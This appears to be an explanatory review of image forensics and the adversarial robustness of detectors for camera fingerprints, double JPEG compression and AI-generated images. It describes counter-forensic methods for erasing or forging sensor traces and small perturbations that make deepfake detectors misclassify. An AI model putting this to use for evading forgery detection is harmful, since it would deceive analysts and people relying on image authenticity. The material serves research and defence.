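# Adversarial robustness of detectors that read sensor noise and compression traces

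## What are sensor-noise and compression traces, and how do detectors read them?

Digital image forensics is the study of where an image file came from and what happened to it afterwards, including which camera took it, whether someone pasted an object into it, and whether an image generator made it. Much of the evidence is too faint for a viewer to notice. The sensor, the camera's software, the compression format, the editing program and the generator each leave a statistical mark in the file that doesn't depend on what the image shows. These marks are called forensic traces, and a forensic detector is a classifier that relies mainly on them. Steganalysis, the neighbouring field of detecting messages hidden in a file's noise, deals with similar signals, and researchers in forensics have adopted several of its tools.

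People can deliberately alter a file to defeat a detector. Researchers in object recognition have studied such attacks closely and developed standard defences, which rest on the assumption that a tiny change to the pixels doesn't change the right answer. But a forensic detector relies mostly on tiny differences between pixels, so how well the standard defences work for it depends on what the traces are and how strong they are.

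### From the lens to the file

No lens focuses every wavelength of light on the same spot, so the red, green and blue parts of a photograph are slightly displaced against one another. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) reviews methods that measure this displacement. Behind the lens, the sensor uses a grid of light-sensitive cells to turn photons into electrons. Manufacturing leaves some cells slightly more sensitive than others, and the resulting pattern stays the same in every picture the sensor takes. This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), serves as a fingerprint of the individual camera.

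Each cell also sits behind a colour filter and records only red, green or blue light. The camera's software calculates the two missing colours from neighbouring cells, a step called demosaicing. Two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are therefore calculated. Because the filters repeat in a fixed pattern, the calculated values depend on their neighbours in a periodic way, which produces sharp peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. Camera models differ in their filter layouts and interpolation methods, so a region pasted in from another model disrupts this periodic pattern.

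After colour correction and sharpening, the camera usually saves a JPEG. JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to convert each block into 64 frequency coefficients. It then divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This rounding, called quantisation, makes the file smaller but discards information. It leaves a faint grid along the block borders and makes each coefficient a multiple of its step size. Different cameras and programs use different tables of step sizes, so the step sizes are also a clue to the file's origin.

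Suppose someone pastes a car from another photograph into a street scene, enlarges it to fit, blurs its outline and saves the file again. Enlarging the car requires interpolation, which leaves periodic correlations much like those of demosaicing. The car also has the wrong sensor pattern and probably a block grid that does not line up with the rest of the picture. Saving the file compresses the whole picture as a JPEG a second time. *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020) sorts all such marks by origin into acquisition, coding and editing. It adds that forgers can use smoothing operations such as median filtering to hide the marks of earlier processing, though median filtering also leaves marks, and there are detectors for those.

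### The sensor fingerprint and the correlation test

The usual mathematical description of PRNU is a multiplication. Fridrich, in *Sensor Defects in Digital Image Forensic*, starts from a longer equation with terms for heat-generated electrons and stuck pixels, then folds everything except the sensitivity differences into a single noise term. That leaves

image = scene × (1 + K) + noise

where K holds one small number for each pixel and the product runs pixel by pixel. A cell with K = 0.01 reports 101 where a perfectly average cell reports 100. It follows that the trace grows with brightness and vanishes in black areas. It is also missing where the sensor has saturated.

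For a uniform grey picture at level 128, halfway up the 8-bit scale, Fridrich gives an average energy of 0.5 for the term scene × K. The square root of that gives a typical deviation of about 0.7 grey levels. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, measured his own iPhone and found K mostly between −0.01 and 0.01, which at level 128 means deviations of up to about 1.3 grey levels. Fridrich adds that the energy varies strongly from one camera model to another, so 0.7 is best taken as an order of magnitude. It is still well below the several grey levels that experimenters usually allow an attacker.

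A signal this weak is invisible next to the content of the scene, so the analyst first removes the content. A denoising filter F produces a smoothed version of the image Y, and subtraction leaves the residual:

W = Y − F(Y)

The residual contains scene × K, random noise, and whatever content the filter failed to take out, which is worst around edges and in textured areas. Within a single residual the PRNU term is much weaker than everything else. But the random part changes from shot to shot while K does not, so combining many pictures from one camera brings the fingerprint out. Fridrich's estimate for each pixel is

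K̂ = Σ (W × Y) / Σ Y²

summed over the pictures. This is an average that gives bright pictures more weight, since they carry more of the trace. The best material is dull: out-of-focus shots of a bright, cloudy sky. According to Fridrich as few as 20 ordinary photographs can give a good estimate, or about half as many pictures of sky. Croitoru, Hondru and Ionescu (2025), in *PRNU-Bench*, cite an older finding that the plain correlation test needs more than 50 to reach its best accuracy, so the number evidently depends on the camera and on what counts as good. The analyst then subtracts the row and column averages from K̂. Demosaicing leaves regular patterns that all cameras of a model share, and without this step they would produce false matches.

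To test whether a new photograph came from the camera, the analyst computes its residual W and checks it for the fingerprint using the normalised correlation between W and K̂ × Y. This is calculated by subtracting the mean from each, multiplying them pixel by pixel, adding up the results, and dividing by the product of their lengths. A perfect match gives 1, but real matches score far lower. Farid's iPhone fingerprint correlated at only 0.073 with the residual of a group portrait from the same phone. When he ran the test on 100,000 randomly chosen Flickr photographs of the same size, the highest correlation was 0.0428 and the median was 0.0056. Each pixel provides only weak evidence, but the evidence adds up over a very large number of pixels.

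Raw correlations differ between sensors, so practitioners mostly use a ratio called the peak-to-correlation energy. The analyst slides the fingerprint across the residual and computes the correlation at every offset, then divides the square of the highest correlation by the average squared correlation at all offsets away from that peak. In the largest test that Fridrich reports, on 1,024,050 Flickr images from 6,896 cameras, a threshold of 60 missed 2.4% of true matches and gave about 2.4 false alarms per 100,000 comparisons. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, describes 60 as the threshold now in wide use.

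The same test, run on small blocks of a single photograph, locates forgeries, since a pasted region lacks the expected fingerprint. Fridrich recommends blocks of 64 or 128 pixels a side. Dark, saturated or heavily textured blocks correlate poorly even when unaltered, so the method also needs a predictor, fitted to the camera, that estimates how high an unaltered block's correlation should be. In one demonstration, an editor covered a girl in a photograph with pieces of house siding. The algorithm still found the altered region after JPEG compression at quality 75, after denoising followed by compression at quality 90, and after reduction to 60% of the original size. These are ordinary operations, but people can also remove or copy a fingerprint deliberately. An edit that keeps the pixels in place, such as recolouring a stain to look like blood, leaves the fingerprint intact, so the test misses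 it.

Both the model and the test have weaknesses. *PRNU Emphasis* (2022) argues that the simple multiplication holds only if the camera maps light to pixel values by gamma correction (a plain power curve), and reports a higher detection rate with a more general model. The test also requires every pixel of the photograph to line up with the cell that recorded it. Kirchner describes how newer cameras break this alignment by warping the picture to correct lens distortion, shifting video frames to steady them, and merging several exposures with different local displacements into one high-dynamic-range image. Croitoru and colleagues found that identification from shrunken images is still possible but significantly worse. Their study covers 126 sensors in devices released as late as 2024, and still starts from the residual, the averaged fingerprint and a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

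### How a second compression shows up in the coefficients

Compression traces work differently. The evidence is in how often each coefficient value occurs, and simple arithmetic is enough to see why. Let q₁ be the step size of the first save at some frequency and q₂ that of the second. *Block-level Double JPEG Compression Detection for Image Forgery Localization* (2020) gives the stored number after two saves, ignoring the small errors from converting back to pixels in between, as

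round( round(F / q₁) × q₁ / q₂ )

where F is the original coefficient. Suppose the original coefficients spread evenly, with 100 of them in every interval of length one. (Real ones pile up around zero and thin out on both sides, but an even spread keeps the numbers readable.) The table counts how many coefficients end up at each stored value from 0 to 10.

| Stored value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
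|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved once, step 3 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Saved with step 5, then step 3 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

After the first save, every value is a multiple of 5: 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30. Dividing these by 3 gives 0, 1.67, 3.33, 5, 6.67, 8.33 and 10, which round to 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The bins at 1, 4, 6 and 9 are therefore empty, and the pattern repeats every five values. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) shows the same kind of empty bins in a real image saved at quality 70 and then at quality 90.

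The count at a stored value v depends on how many multiples of q₁ lie between q₂ × (v − ½) and q₂ × (v + ½). If the first step was larger, some of these intervals contain no multiples, which produces the gaps. If the first step was smaller, every interval contains at least one multiple and the trace shrinks to a ripple. With step 2 followed by step 7, the counts alternate between 600 and 800, where a single save would give 700 throughout. With step 2 followed by step 6, every count is 600, the same as after a single save at step 6, so the histogram at that frequency contains no trace of the first save. This is why *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) singles out images whose first save was at higher quality as the hard case.

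Detection results are consistent with the arithmetic. Nowroozi and colleagues report one detector's area under the curve, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The detector scored 1.00 when the first save was at quality 50 and the second at 70, 0.58 when the first was at 90 and the second at 50, and 0.50 when both were at the same quality.

Detectors can also use this trace to locate the edit in the doctored street photograph. The street went through JPEG twice on the same block grid, so its histograms have gaps. The car came from elsewhere, and its old grid can sit in 64 positions relative to the new one, only one of which lines up. The car therefore has a 63/64 probability of looking like a region that was compressed only once. Verdoliva shows examples in which methods based on JPEG artefacts correctly mark a forged region but do far worse after a further light compression (quality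 90) or a reduction to 90% of the image's size, which is roughly what social networks do to every upload.

### Making a network respond to the trace

Neural networks built for object recognition are badly suited to reading these traces. They normally shrink a picture to a small fixed size first, and as Verdoliva notes, resizing destroys the fine structure that contains the traces. Even at full size, the contrast between a white wall and a dark window is hundreds of times larger than a PRNU deviation, so a network in training will learn to use that contrast instead.

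Detectors can filter out an image's content before classifying it, a technique older than deep learning. A high-pass filter compares each pixel with a value predicted from its neighbours. The simplest one doubles a pixel's value and subtracts the pixels to its left and right. It returns 0 for a smooth slope with values 100, 101, 102, and 2 for the values 100, 101, 100, so it removes the slope and doubles the one-level bump. In steganalysis, researchers combined many such filters, counted how often particular combinations of neighbouring filter outputs, or residuals, occur, and trained classifiers on the counts. These feature sets, known as rich models, worked just as well for detecting forgeries.

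Later designers put the filtering inside the network. Some use fixed rich-model filters as the first layer and train only the layers after it. Others train the first layer too, but constrain its weights so that it remains a high-pass filter and suppresses the scene. For compression traces, some feed the network histograms of DCT coefficients, like the ones above, instead of pixels. In another approach, the network learns to extract the residual itself, which its developers call a noiseprint. They train a denoising network on pairs of image patches to distinguish pairs that share both a camera model and a position in the frame from all other pairs. The content of the patches does not help with this task, so the trained network outputs an image-sized map in which the marks of the camera model stand out and the scene is mostly gone. Verdoliva writes that model-level marks are much stronger than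 PRNU but cannot distinguish two phones of the same model.

Trained detectors of this kind can be very accurate on familiar data. In a 2013 forensics challenge, before deep networks became dominant, the best machine-learning methods were around 94% accurate. Verdoliva warns that accuracy can fall close to 50%, which is chance level for a two-way decision, on images from an unrelated dataset. Different cameras or a different processing chain are enough to cause this drop, even without an attacker.

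### Traces of image generators

A generated image never passed through a sensor, but the generator leaves marks of its own. Many generators work on a small array of numbers and enlarge it step by step to the final size, which leaves periodic patterns for the same reason that enlarging part of a photograph does. These marks vary with the generator's design. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) attributes those of Stable Diffusion v1.5 mainly to its autoencoder, the pair of networks that compresses images into a small "latent" array and expands them again. It also describes grid-like artefacts from VQDM, a generator whose latent array holds entries from a fixed codebook.

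One family of detectors tests how well a generator can reproduce an image, rather than describing such patterns. Most current generators are diffusion models, networks trained to remove noise from images step by step until pure noise becomes a picture. The process can also run backwards, from a picture to the noise that would have produced it. Running it backwards and then forwards again tends to reproduce a generated image more accurately than a photograph, presumably because the generated image is already one the model can make.

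DIRE, the method that started this line of work, performs the whole round trip in pixel space. It converts the image x to noise, regenerates it, and keeps the absolute difference at each pixel:

DIRE(x) = | x − reconstruct(invert(x)) |

A classifier trained on these difference maps makes the decision. LaRE² avoids most of the computation by working on the latent array. It adds known random noise to the latent version of the image, uses the diffusion model to predict that noise in a single step, and averages the squared prediction error over several noise samples. AEROBLADE skips diffusion and passes the image once through the autoencoder's encoder and decoder. It then measures the distance between input and output with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. It compares that distance with a threshold, so there is no classifier to train.

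DIRE's feature is very close in form to the PRNU residual W = Y − F(Y), with a generator in place of the denoising filter. Both methods subtract the part of the image that a model can reproduce and classify the remainder, which is small by construction. This works well on untampered images. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, DIRE was nearly perfect on the generator it was trained on and significantly worse on unfamiliar ones, while LaRE² and AEROBLADE generalized better.

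### The basic terms of attack and defence

The vocabulary of attack and defence comes from object recognition and is easiest to follow there. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier err. For example, a classifier that tells cats from dogs might label an altered photograph of a cat as a dog, even though any person would still call it a cat.

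"Slightly" needs a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one pixel, and authors usually state it as a fraction of the 255 grey levels. A budget of 8/255 permits every pixel to move by up to eight levels in either direction. Write L for the loss, a number that grows as the classifier puts less probability on the correct label y. The attacker then wants the perturbation δ that solves

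maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in absolute value

where f is the classifier and x the picture. The standard way to look for it is projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random perturbation within the budget, the attacker computes for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount α in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that has left the budget:

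δ ← clip( δ + α × sign(∇L), −ε, ε )

After tens of repetitions, or a hundred, the classifier usually labels the picture of a cat as a dog. Its accuracy on pictures altered this way is called robust accuracy, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures is called clean accuracy.

PGD needs the gradient ∇L, which requires full knowledge of the classifier, known as white-box access. An attacker with black-box access cannot see inside the classifier, and commonly computes the perturbation against a substitute instead. If the perturbation also fools the target, the attack is said to transfer. An attack designed with knowledge of the target's defence is called adaptive, and is a harder and more informative test of that defence.

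Of the two standard defences, adversarial training changes how the classifier learns. At each training step the defender runs PGD against the classifier in its current state and trains it on the resulting pictures with their correct labels. With θ for the classifier's weights, the aim is

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ within ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The inner maximization finds the attacker's best perturbation, and the outer minimization adjusts the classifier to counter it. A pixel-level pattern that an attacker can flip within the budget no longer helps lower this loss, so the classifier must rely on features that survive, such as the shape of the ears.

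A manifold-based defence cleans the classifier's input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Images that look like natural pictures are a tiny subset of all possible pixel arrangements, and the term "manifold" treats that subset as a thin curved surface in a space with one dimension per pixel. An adversarial perturbation pushes a picture slightly off this surface. The defence maps the picture to the nearest image that is plausible under a model of clean data, then passes the result to the classifier. This mapping step is called purification. Today it usually adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to denoise the result. A purified photo of a cat still clearly shows a cat, but it differs from the original in many small details, such as the grain of the fur and the texture of the carpet.

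## How do attacks on forensic detectors differ from attacks on object classifiers?

An attacker can make an object classifier call a cat a dog only by adding a pattern to the photograph that misleads the classifier. Removing the evidence would mean painting over the cat's visible features, such as its ears and whiskers, and a classifier that then stopped answering "cat" wouldn't be making a mistake. A forger can also fool a forensic detector by erasing the trace that reveals the forgery, or by replacing it with the trace of an untouched photograph. Viewers can't see these traces, so the picture still shows what the forger wants it to show.

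### Misleading the model or removing the trace

A forger can fool a forensic detector by adding a pattern to the image or by removing the trace that the detector reads. An added pattern leaves the trace in the file, so a different detector may still read it correctly. Removing the trace defeats every detector that depends on it, including ones the forger has never heard of. A person can check an object classifier's answer by looking at the attacked photograph, but once a forensic trace is gone, nobody can check whether the photograph was forged unless some other trace has survived.

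Researchers call the removal or forging of traces counter-forensics. Verdoliva describes methods that flatten the spectral peaks left by resizing, remove a photograph's PRNU fingerprint, or insert another camera's fingerprint, which would point an analyst to the wrong device. Later methods use neural networks. One reduces the traces of an image generator and adds those of a real camera, so that detectors attribute the synthetic image to that camera. Its developers needed no information about the detectors. Diffusion purification, designed as a defence, can also work as counter-forensics when a forger runs it on a forgery.

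In *Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against CNN-based Image Forgery Detectors*, Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues trained four detectors to recognise blurring, JPEG compression, median filtering and resizing. They then attacked one of the four, a small network with a high-pass first layer, by changing every pixel by exactly one grey level, and ran all four on the attacked images. The targeted network's detection rate fell to zero or nearly zero for every operation. For blurring, compression and resizing, the other three detectors' rates also fell, to about 18% at most. But two of them still detected more than 99% of the images altered with a strong median filter (a 7 × 7 window).

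The researchers concluded that, at least for median filtering, the perturbation had exploited weaknesses of one network without restoring what the filter had destroyed. So they turned to a generative network designed for restoration. The original version did poorly on the strong filter, and the four detectors still caught 70% to 98% of the images. After they trained it against a stronger opposing network, each detector caught fewer than half.

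Forgers can also switch to a different image, whereas an adversarial example is usually defined as a perturbed version of a given one. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, point out that someone who needs a portrait for a fake account doesn't need a particular face. If a detector catches 90% of synthetic portraits, the forger can expect to get one past it after uploading about ten, without perturbing any of them.

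### What survives saving and uploading

An attack algorithm works with fractions of a grey level, but image files store whole levels, so saving the image rounds away any change smaller than half a level. Carlini and Farid encountered this problem early on when they attacked a detector of generated images that was then among the best, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 or more. Saving the image as a PNG, a lossless format, erased the smallest perturbations that fooled the detector.

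They therefore limited the attack to changes of one whole level. With full access to the detector, this still reduced its AUC to 0.0005, meaning that it ranked almost every fake as more authentic than almost every photograph. Changing 1% of the pixels by one level made half of the fakes pass as real. Making half of the real photographs look fake required changes to just under 7% of the pixels. They estimated that fooling the detector took perturbations roughly ten times smaller than fooling an object classifier of the same design. Averaging many of these perturbations revealed a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had learned a compression artefact in its training data.

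Images shared online usually go through lossy compression, which removes fine detail of every kind. Verdoliva reports a detector's accuracy on videos with manipulated faces, with and without a simple one-step attack.

| | Uncompressed | High-quality compression | Low-quality compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.93% | 98.13% | 87.81% |
| Strongest attack (ε = 3 grey levels) | 52.23% | 82.00% | 80.30% |

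The attack lowers the detector's performance by 48 percentage points on uncompressed video, 16 after light compression and fewer than 8 after heavy compression. But heavy compression alone lowers performance by 12 points, because it removes the forensic trace as well as the adversarial perturbation. A platform that compressed every upload would weaken this attack but miss more ordinary forgeries. The attack was also basic, and attackers who expect compression can prepare for it.

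### Early findings that attacks rarely transfer

Forgers seldom have a copy of the detector that an analyst will use, so it matters whether an attack computed on one detector works on another. Attacks on object classifiers often do transfer in this way. Barni, Kallas and colleagues tested whether attacks on detectors of image manipulation do too, in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018). They trained networks to recognise median filtering and resizing to 80% of the original size. The networks differed in design, in the photographs used for training, or in both.

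Barni and colleagues' main attack changed pixels in small steps until the network made an error. With very small steps, it fooled the network it was designed to fool in essentially every case, but it transferred to other networks in only 0% to 18% of cases. With steps ten times as large, the average change grew to about 2.5 grey levels, and transfer depended on the task. Attacks on median-filter detectors transferred in 80% to 94% of cases. Attacks on resizing detectors transferred in 69% of cases for one pair of networks and in fewer than 1% for the other three pairs. A second attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, transferred well in only one of sixteen settings. They concluded that adversarial examples in this field are "generally non-transferable".

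That conclusion depends heavily on the small-step attack, which changed pixels by only about a quarter of a grey level. Rounding would erase most of that change, so a forger would have needed a stronger attack. However, Barni and colleagues repeated their tests with rounding and reported that it had little effect on transfer and mainly weakened the attack against the detector it was designed to fool.

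In *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao and Stamm (2021) found even less transfer. They trained six network designs on the same data, each in three versions that differed only in how they divided images into classes. The first version distinguished altered from unaltered images. The second had a class for each type of editing, and the third had a class for each type at each setting, 16 classes in all. An iterative attack on the two-class version fooled its target in 87% of cases on average. Its success rate was zero on the other two versions for all six designs.

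Verdoliva suggests that attacks transfer poorly in forensics because adversarial noise occupies the same high frequencies as the traces, so it depends closely on how each network processes them. This may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why strong enough attacks on median-filter detectors transferred so well.

### Stronger attacks and similar detectors

In *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020) blame weak attacks for the failures to transfer between networks. Standard attack software minimises distortion, so it stops as soon as the target network errs. The altered image lies just across that network's decision boundary, and a second network with a slightly different boundary still classifies it correctly. Li and colleagues instead required the target to err by a set margin. For one pair of median-filter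 detectors, PGD's success rate on the second network rose from 5% to 95%, while the typical change grew from about 0.1 to 1.4 grey levels (converted from the reported signal-to-noise ratios). For resizing detectors, success rates across several attacks rose from 0–2% to 52–84%, but only with changes of around 8 grey levels.

Attack strength therefore explains much of the 2018 result, but the task matters too. Li and colleagues also ran a different attack on the same pair of network designs for both tasks, changing pixels by about one grey level. It transferred in 52% of cases for median filtering and 3% for resizing. Part of this gap arose because the attack also succeeded less often on its own target for resizing (31%) than for median filtering (86%). Zhao and Stamm ran their iterative attack at only one setting, so it is unknown whether a larger margin would also raise the zero rates they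 found.

Carlini and Farid found that attacks on detectors of generated images transferred well with very little distortion. They trained their own detector, which was weaker than the target and had fewer layers, and computed image changes of at most one grey level to fool it. The altered images reduced the target's AUC from 0.96 to 0.22. However, the two detectors were similar. Both were residual networks (ResNets), a common type of convolutional network, and both were trained on images from the same generator.

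The largest test of transfer so far, *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), confirms that this similarity matters. The researchers started from 4,800 real images and 19,200 images from four text-to-image models. They perturbed each image with three attack methods at three budgets (8, 16 and 32 grey levels), producing 216,000 attacked images. They computed every perturbation against seven detectors at once, four of them convolutional networks and three built on CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions.

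The attacks on each of the seven detectors, run before the images were released, used only the other six, first one at a time and then together. The table gives the fall in AUC at a perturbation budget of 16/255, as a percentage of the AUC on clean images. The attack perturbs both real and generated images, so a fall of more than about half means that the detector usually rates real images as more likely to be generated than the generated ones.

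| Detector under attack | Least effective single source | Most effective single source | Other six together |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3.6% | 99.3% | 73.5% |
| ResNet without early downsampling | 3.6% | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional design) | 5.9% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Network that reads 9 × 9 patches | 27.8% | 59.4% | 54.7% |
| CLIP with a linear classifier | 3.4% | 91.6% | 86.5% |
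| CLIP, several layers combined | 18.5% | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| CLIP, trained on reconstructed images | 0.6% | 95.3% | 97.6% |

For every CLIP-based detector, the most effective source of perturbations was another CLIP-based detector, and the first two ResNets were each other's most effective source. For six of the seven target detectors, the best single source did more damage than the other six together. Attacking many detectors at once therefore helps because at least one of them is likely to resemble the unknown target, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the target's design.

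A larger budget does little to help attacks transfer between dissimilar detectors. When Eddoubi and colleagues computed attacks on CLIP-based detectors and tried them on the first two ResNets, the AUC fell by 2% to 4% at a budget of 8 levels and by only 5% to 9% at 32, though Li and colleagues found attacks of that strength very effective between manipulation detectors. Some of the transfer among the CLIP-based detectors may also have little to do with forensic traces, since CLIP learned mainly about what pictures show.

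Eddoubi and colleagues then tested the finished set on nine detectors that had not been used to make it. All nine got worse, but by very different amounts. At 16/255, AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.15 for OmniAID, a recent detector, and from 0.93 to 0.34 for another, DDA. The other seven lost between 13% and 28%. Random noise of similar size lowered the AUC of the seven detectors used to make the set by 10% to 16% on average, so much of the loss for the least affected of the nine may come from ordinary image damage. These budgets are also large. Eddoubi and colleagues do not describe the perturbations as imperceptible, and say that 16 and 32 levels cause clearly measurable structural changes. They present doing well on the set as necessary for robustness, but not sufficient.

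Saving the attacked images as PNG files made almost no difference. In the tests on held-out detectors, the attack at 16/255 remained largely effective against the convolutional detectors after JPEG compression at quality 75, with losses of 56% to 83%, although the perturbations weren't designed to withstand compression. Against the CLIP-based detectors, compression reduced the losses from 87–98% to 45–67%. In a small trial on two commercial services, using clean and attacked versions of 50 real and 50 generated images, the attack lowered Sightengine's accuracy on the generated images from 66% to zero and HIVE's from 60% to 44%.

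The transfer studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Attacks that change an image only just enough to fool one manipulation detector rarely fool another, especially among resizing detectors, but stronger attacks often do. For detectors of generated images, transfer seems to depend mostly on how similar the detectors are, and attackers can target several designs at once. This weakens any defence that relies on keeping the detector secret, and it is a reason to be cautious about defences that give each detector a random selection of features.

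### Detectors that have no classifier to fool

Some detectors of generated images, such as AEROBLADE, only measure how well a generator's autoencoder reproduces an image, so an attacker has no trained classifier to target. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) asked whether this makes such detectors safer. They tested AEROBLADE, which Ricker and Fischer had helped develop, and two successors, HFI and RDD. HFI subtracts the reconstruction error for a blurred copy, and RDD adds a comparison with a rotated copy.

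All three detectors treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image was generated. Demchenko and colleagues therefore perturbed generated images so that the autoencoder reproduced them badly, without using any of the detectors. One method targeted the latent array, and the other directly targeted the difference between the image and its reconstruction. The usual distinction between white-box and black-box access hardly applies here, because anyone who generates an image with an open model already has the autoencoder that the analyst would use.

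On 300 generated and 100 real images, detection generally became unreliable (an AUC of 0.5 or less) at a perturbation budget of 3 or 4 grey levels. RDD was slightly more robust than the other detectors. Perturbations computed on one model's autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another model's autoencoder. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors a little, but heavier compression cancelled the gain because it also degraded detection on unattacked images. The more effective of the attack's two versions, which acts on the difference between an image and its reconstruction, was also more noticeable.

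This attack combines the two aims. It uses the same method as an ordinary adversarial perturbation but changes the property that the detectors measure, so it works on all three without being adapted to any of them. But it doesn't turn the image into a convincing photograph. RDD has an optional second score, which measures how well a diffusion model handles the latent version of the image. In a test on 100 Midjourney images, that score began near chance and became more reliable as the perturbation grew, apparently because the perturbation pushed the images away from anything the diffusion model would produce. Adding the score significantly reduced the effect of the latent-array attack but helped much less against the other version.

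## Why do the usual perturbation budgets exceed the signal?

Researchers in object recognition often set the perturbation budget at 8/255, because a change of eight grey levels is hard to see. Visibility is a poor basis for setting the budget for forensic detectors, because the traces they read are even fainter. A PRNU fingerprint shifts a mid-grey pixel by about one level, so a change of eight levels is enough to replace it with a stronger one. Better training can't fix this, because for some pairs of images, no detector can classify both correctly under every perturbation the budget allows.

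### The separation limit

Take two images a and b that belong to different classes and differ by at most 2ε at every pixel. The image halfway between them,

m = (a + b) / 2

differs from each of them by at most ε. An attacker who starts from a can therefore turn it into m within the budget, and so can an attacker who starts from b. Whatever label a classifier gives to m, that label is wrong for one of the two starting points. It follows that no classifier can be right throughout both ε-balls, where the ε-ball around an image is the set of all images within ε of it at every pixel. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier's design, training data or computing power. If a and b differ by no more than ε, the attacker doesn't even need the halfway image and can simply turn one into the other.

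Object classes are far enough apart that this limit does not apply to them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, and searched four datasets for the closest training images with different labels. They set aside a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The table converts their results to grey levels.

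| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25.5 | 51 | 188 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects) | 8 | 16 | 54 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 46 |

Yang and colleagues also proved the converse of the limit. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class stays correct under every perturbation of size up to r. Such a perturbation moves an image at most r from its own class and leaves it at least r from every other class. They concluded that the loss of accuracy in robust object classifiers comes from current training methods, not from the task itself.

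### How close forensic classes are

In forensics, two versions of the same picture can belong to different classes. If the camera's fingerprint K lies between −0.01 and 0.01, as it mostly did for Farid's iPhone, adding or removing it changes even the brightest pixels by at most about 2.5 levels. With a budget of 8/255, any two images that differ by up to 16 levels per pixel can be perturbed into the same image.

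Compression produces similarly close pairs. The earlier example can illustrate this, though the following calculation is not a published measurement. A picture saved with step 5 has coefficients such as 0, 5, 10 and 15. Saving it again with step 3 changes these to 0, 6, 9 and 15, so no coefficient moves by more than 1. JPEG's transform preserves the total squared size of a change, so the typical pixel also moves by no more than one grey level. Even if all 64 coefficients of a block moved by 1 and their effects added up at a single pixel, that pixel would move by about 7 levels. The original and its recompressed copy therefore differ by much less than the 16-level limit.

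*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) derives a limit of this kind for forensics. In its model, an analyst must decide which of two sources produced a long sequence of values, using only the histogram, and an attacker may alter the values by a limited amount. The security margin is the largest distortion at which the analyst can still tell the sources apart reliably. If distortion is measured by the average change, the margin equals the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that reshapes one histogram into the other. If it is measured by the largest change, the margin is the farthest that any value has to move.

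For the histogram with gaps, that distance is a single stored value. If the original coefficients are evenly spread, a picture saved with step 5 and then step 3 differs from the same picture saved once with step 3 in two out of five coefficients, always by one stored value. Shifting those coefficients fills the gaps exactly and changes the typical pixel by 1.9 grey levels. A larger picture gives the analyst more coefficients to count but doesn't change the distance.

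When both saves use the same settings, the versions differ even less. *A New Benchmark and Model for Challenging Image Manipulation Detection* (2023) cites a 2010 observation that fewer coefficients change with each further save at the same quality. *Tamper-evident Image using JPEG Fixed Points* (2025) proves that JPEG has fixed points, which are files that another save leaves unchanged. The original and the resaved copy are then identical, so no detector could tell them apart, even without an attack.

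### A fingerprint that is easy to read and easy to erase

A detector can be extremely reliable on clean images and still fail under a tiny budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a fingerprint adds either +1 or −1 grey level to each of a million pixels, in a fixed pattern, and that the rest of the residual is random noise with a standard deviation of 5 levels. The analyst runs the PRNU correlation test without normalisation, simply summing the products of residual and pattern (a matched filter). The example assumes a strong fingerprint, since the normalised correlation would be about 0.2, compared with the 0.073 that Farid measured on a real photograph.

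When the pattern is present, each pixel contributes 1 on average, so the sum is about 1,000,000, compared with about 0 when the pattern is absent. The noise mostly cancels, so the sum has a standard deviation of only 5 × √1,000,000 = 5,000. The two classes are therefore 200 standard deviations apart, and with a threshold halfway between them, at 500,000, the analyst would almost never make a mistake.

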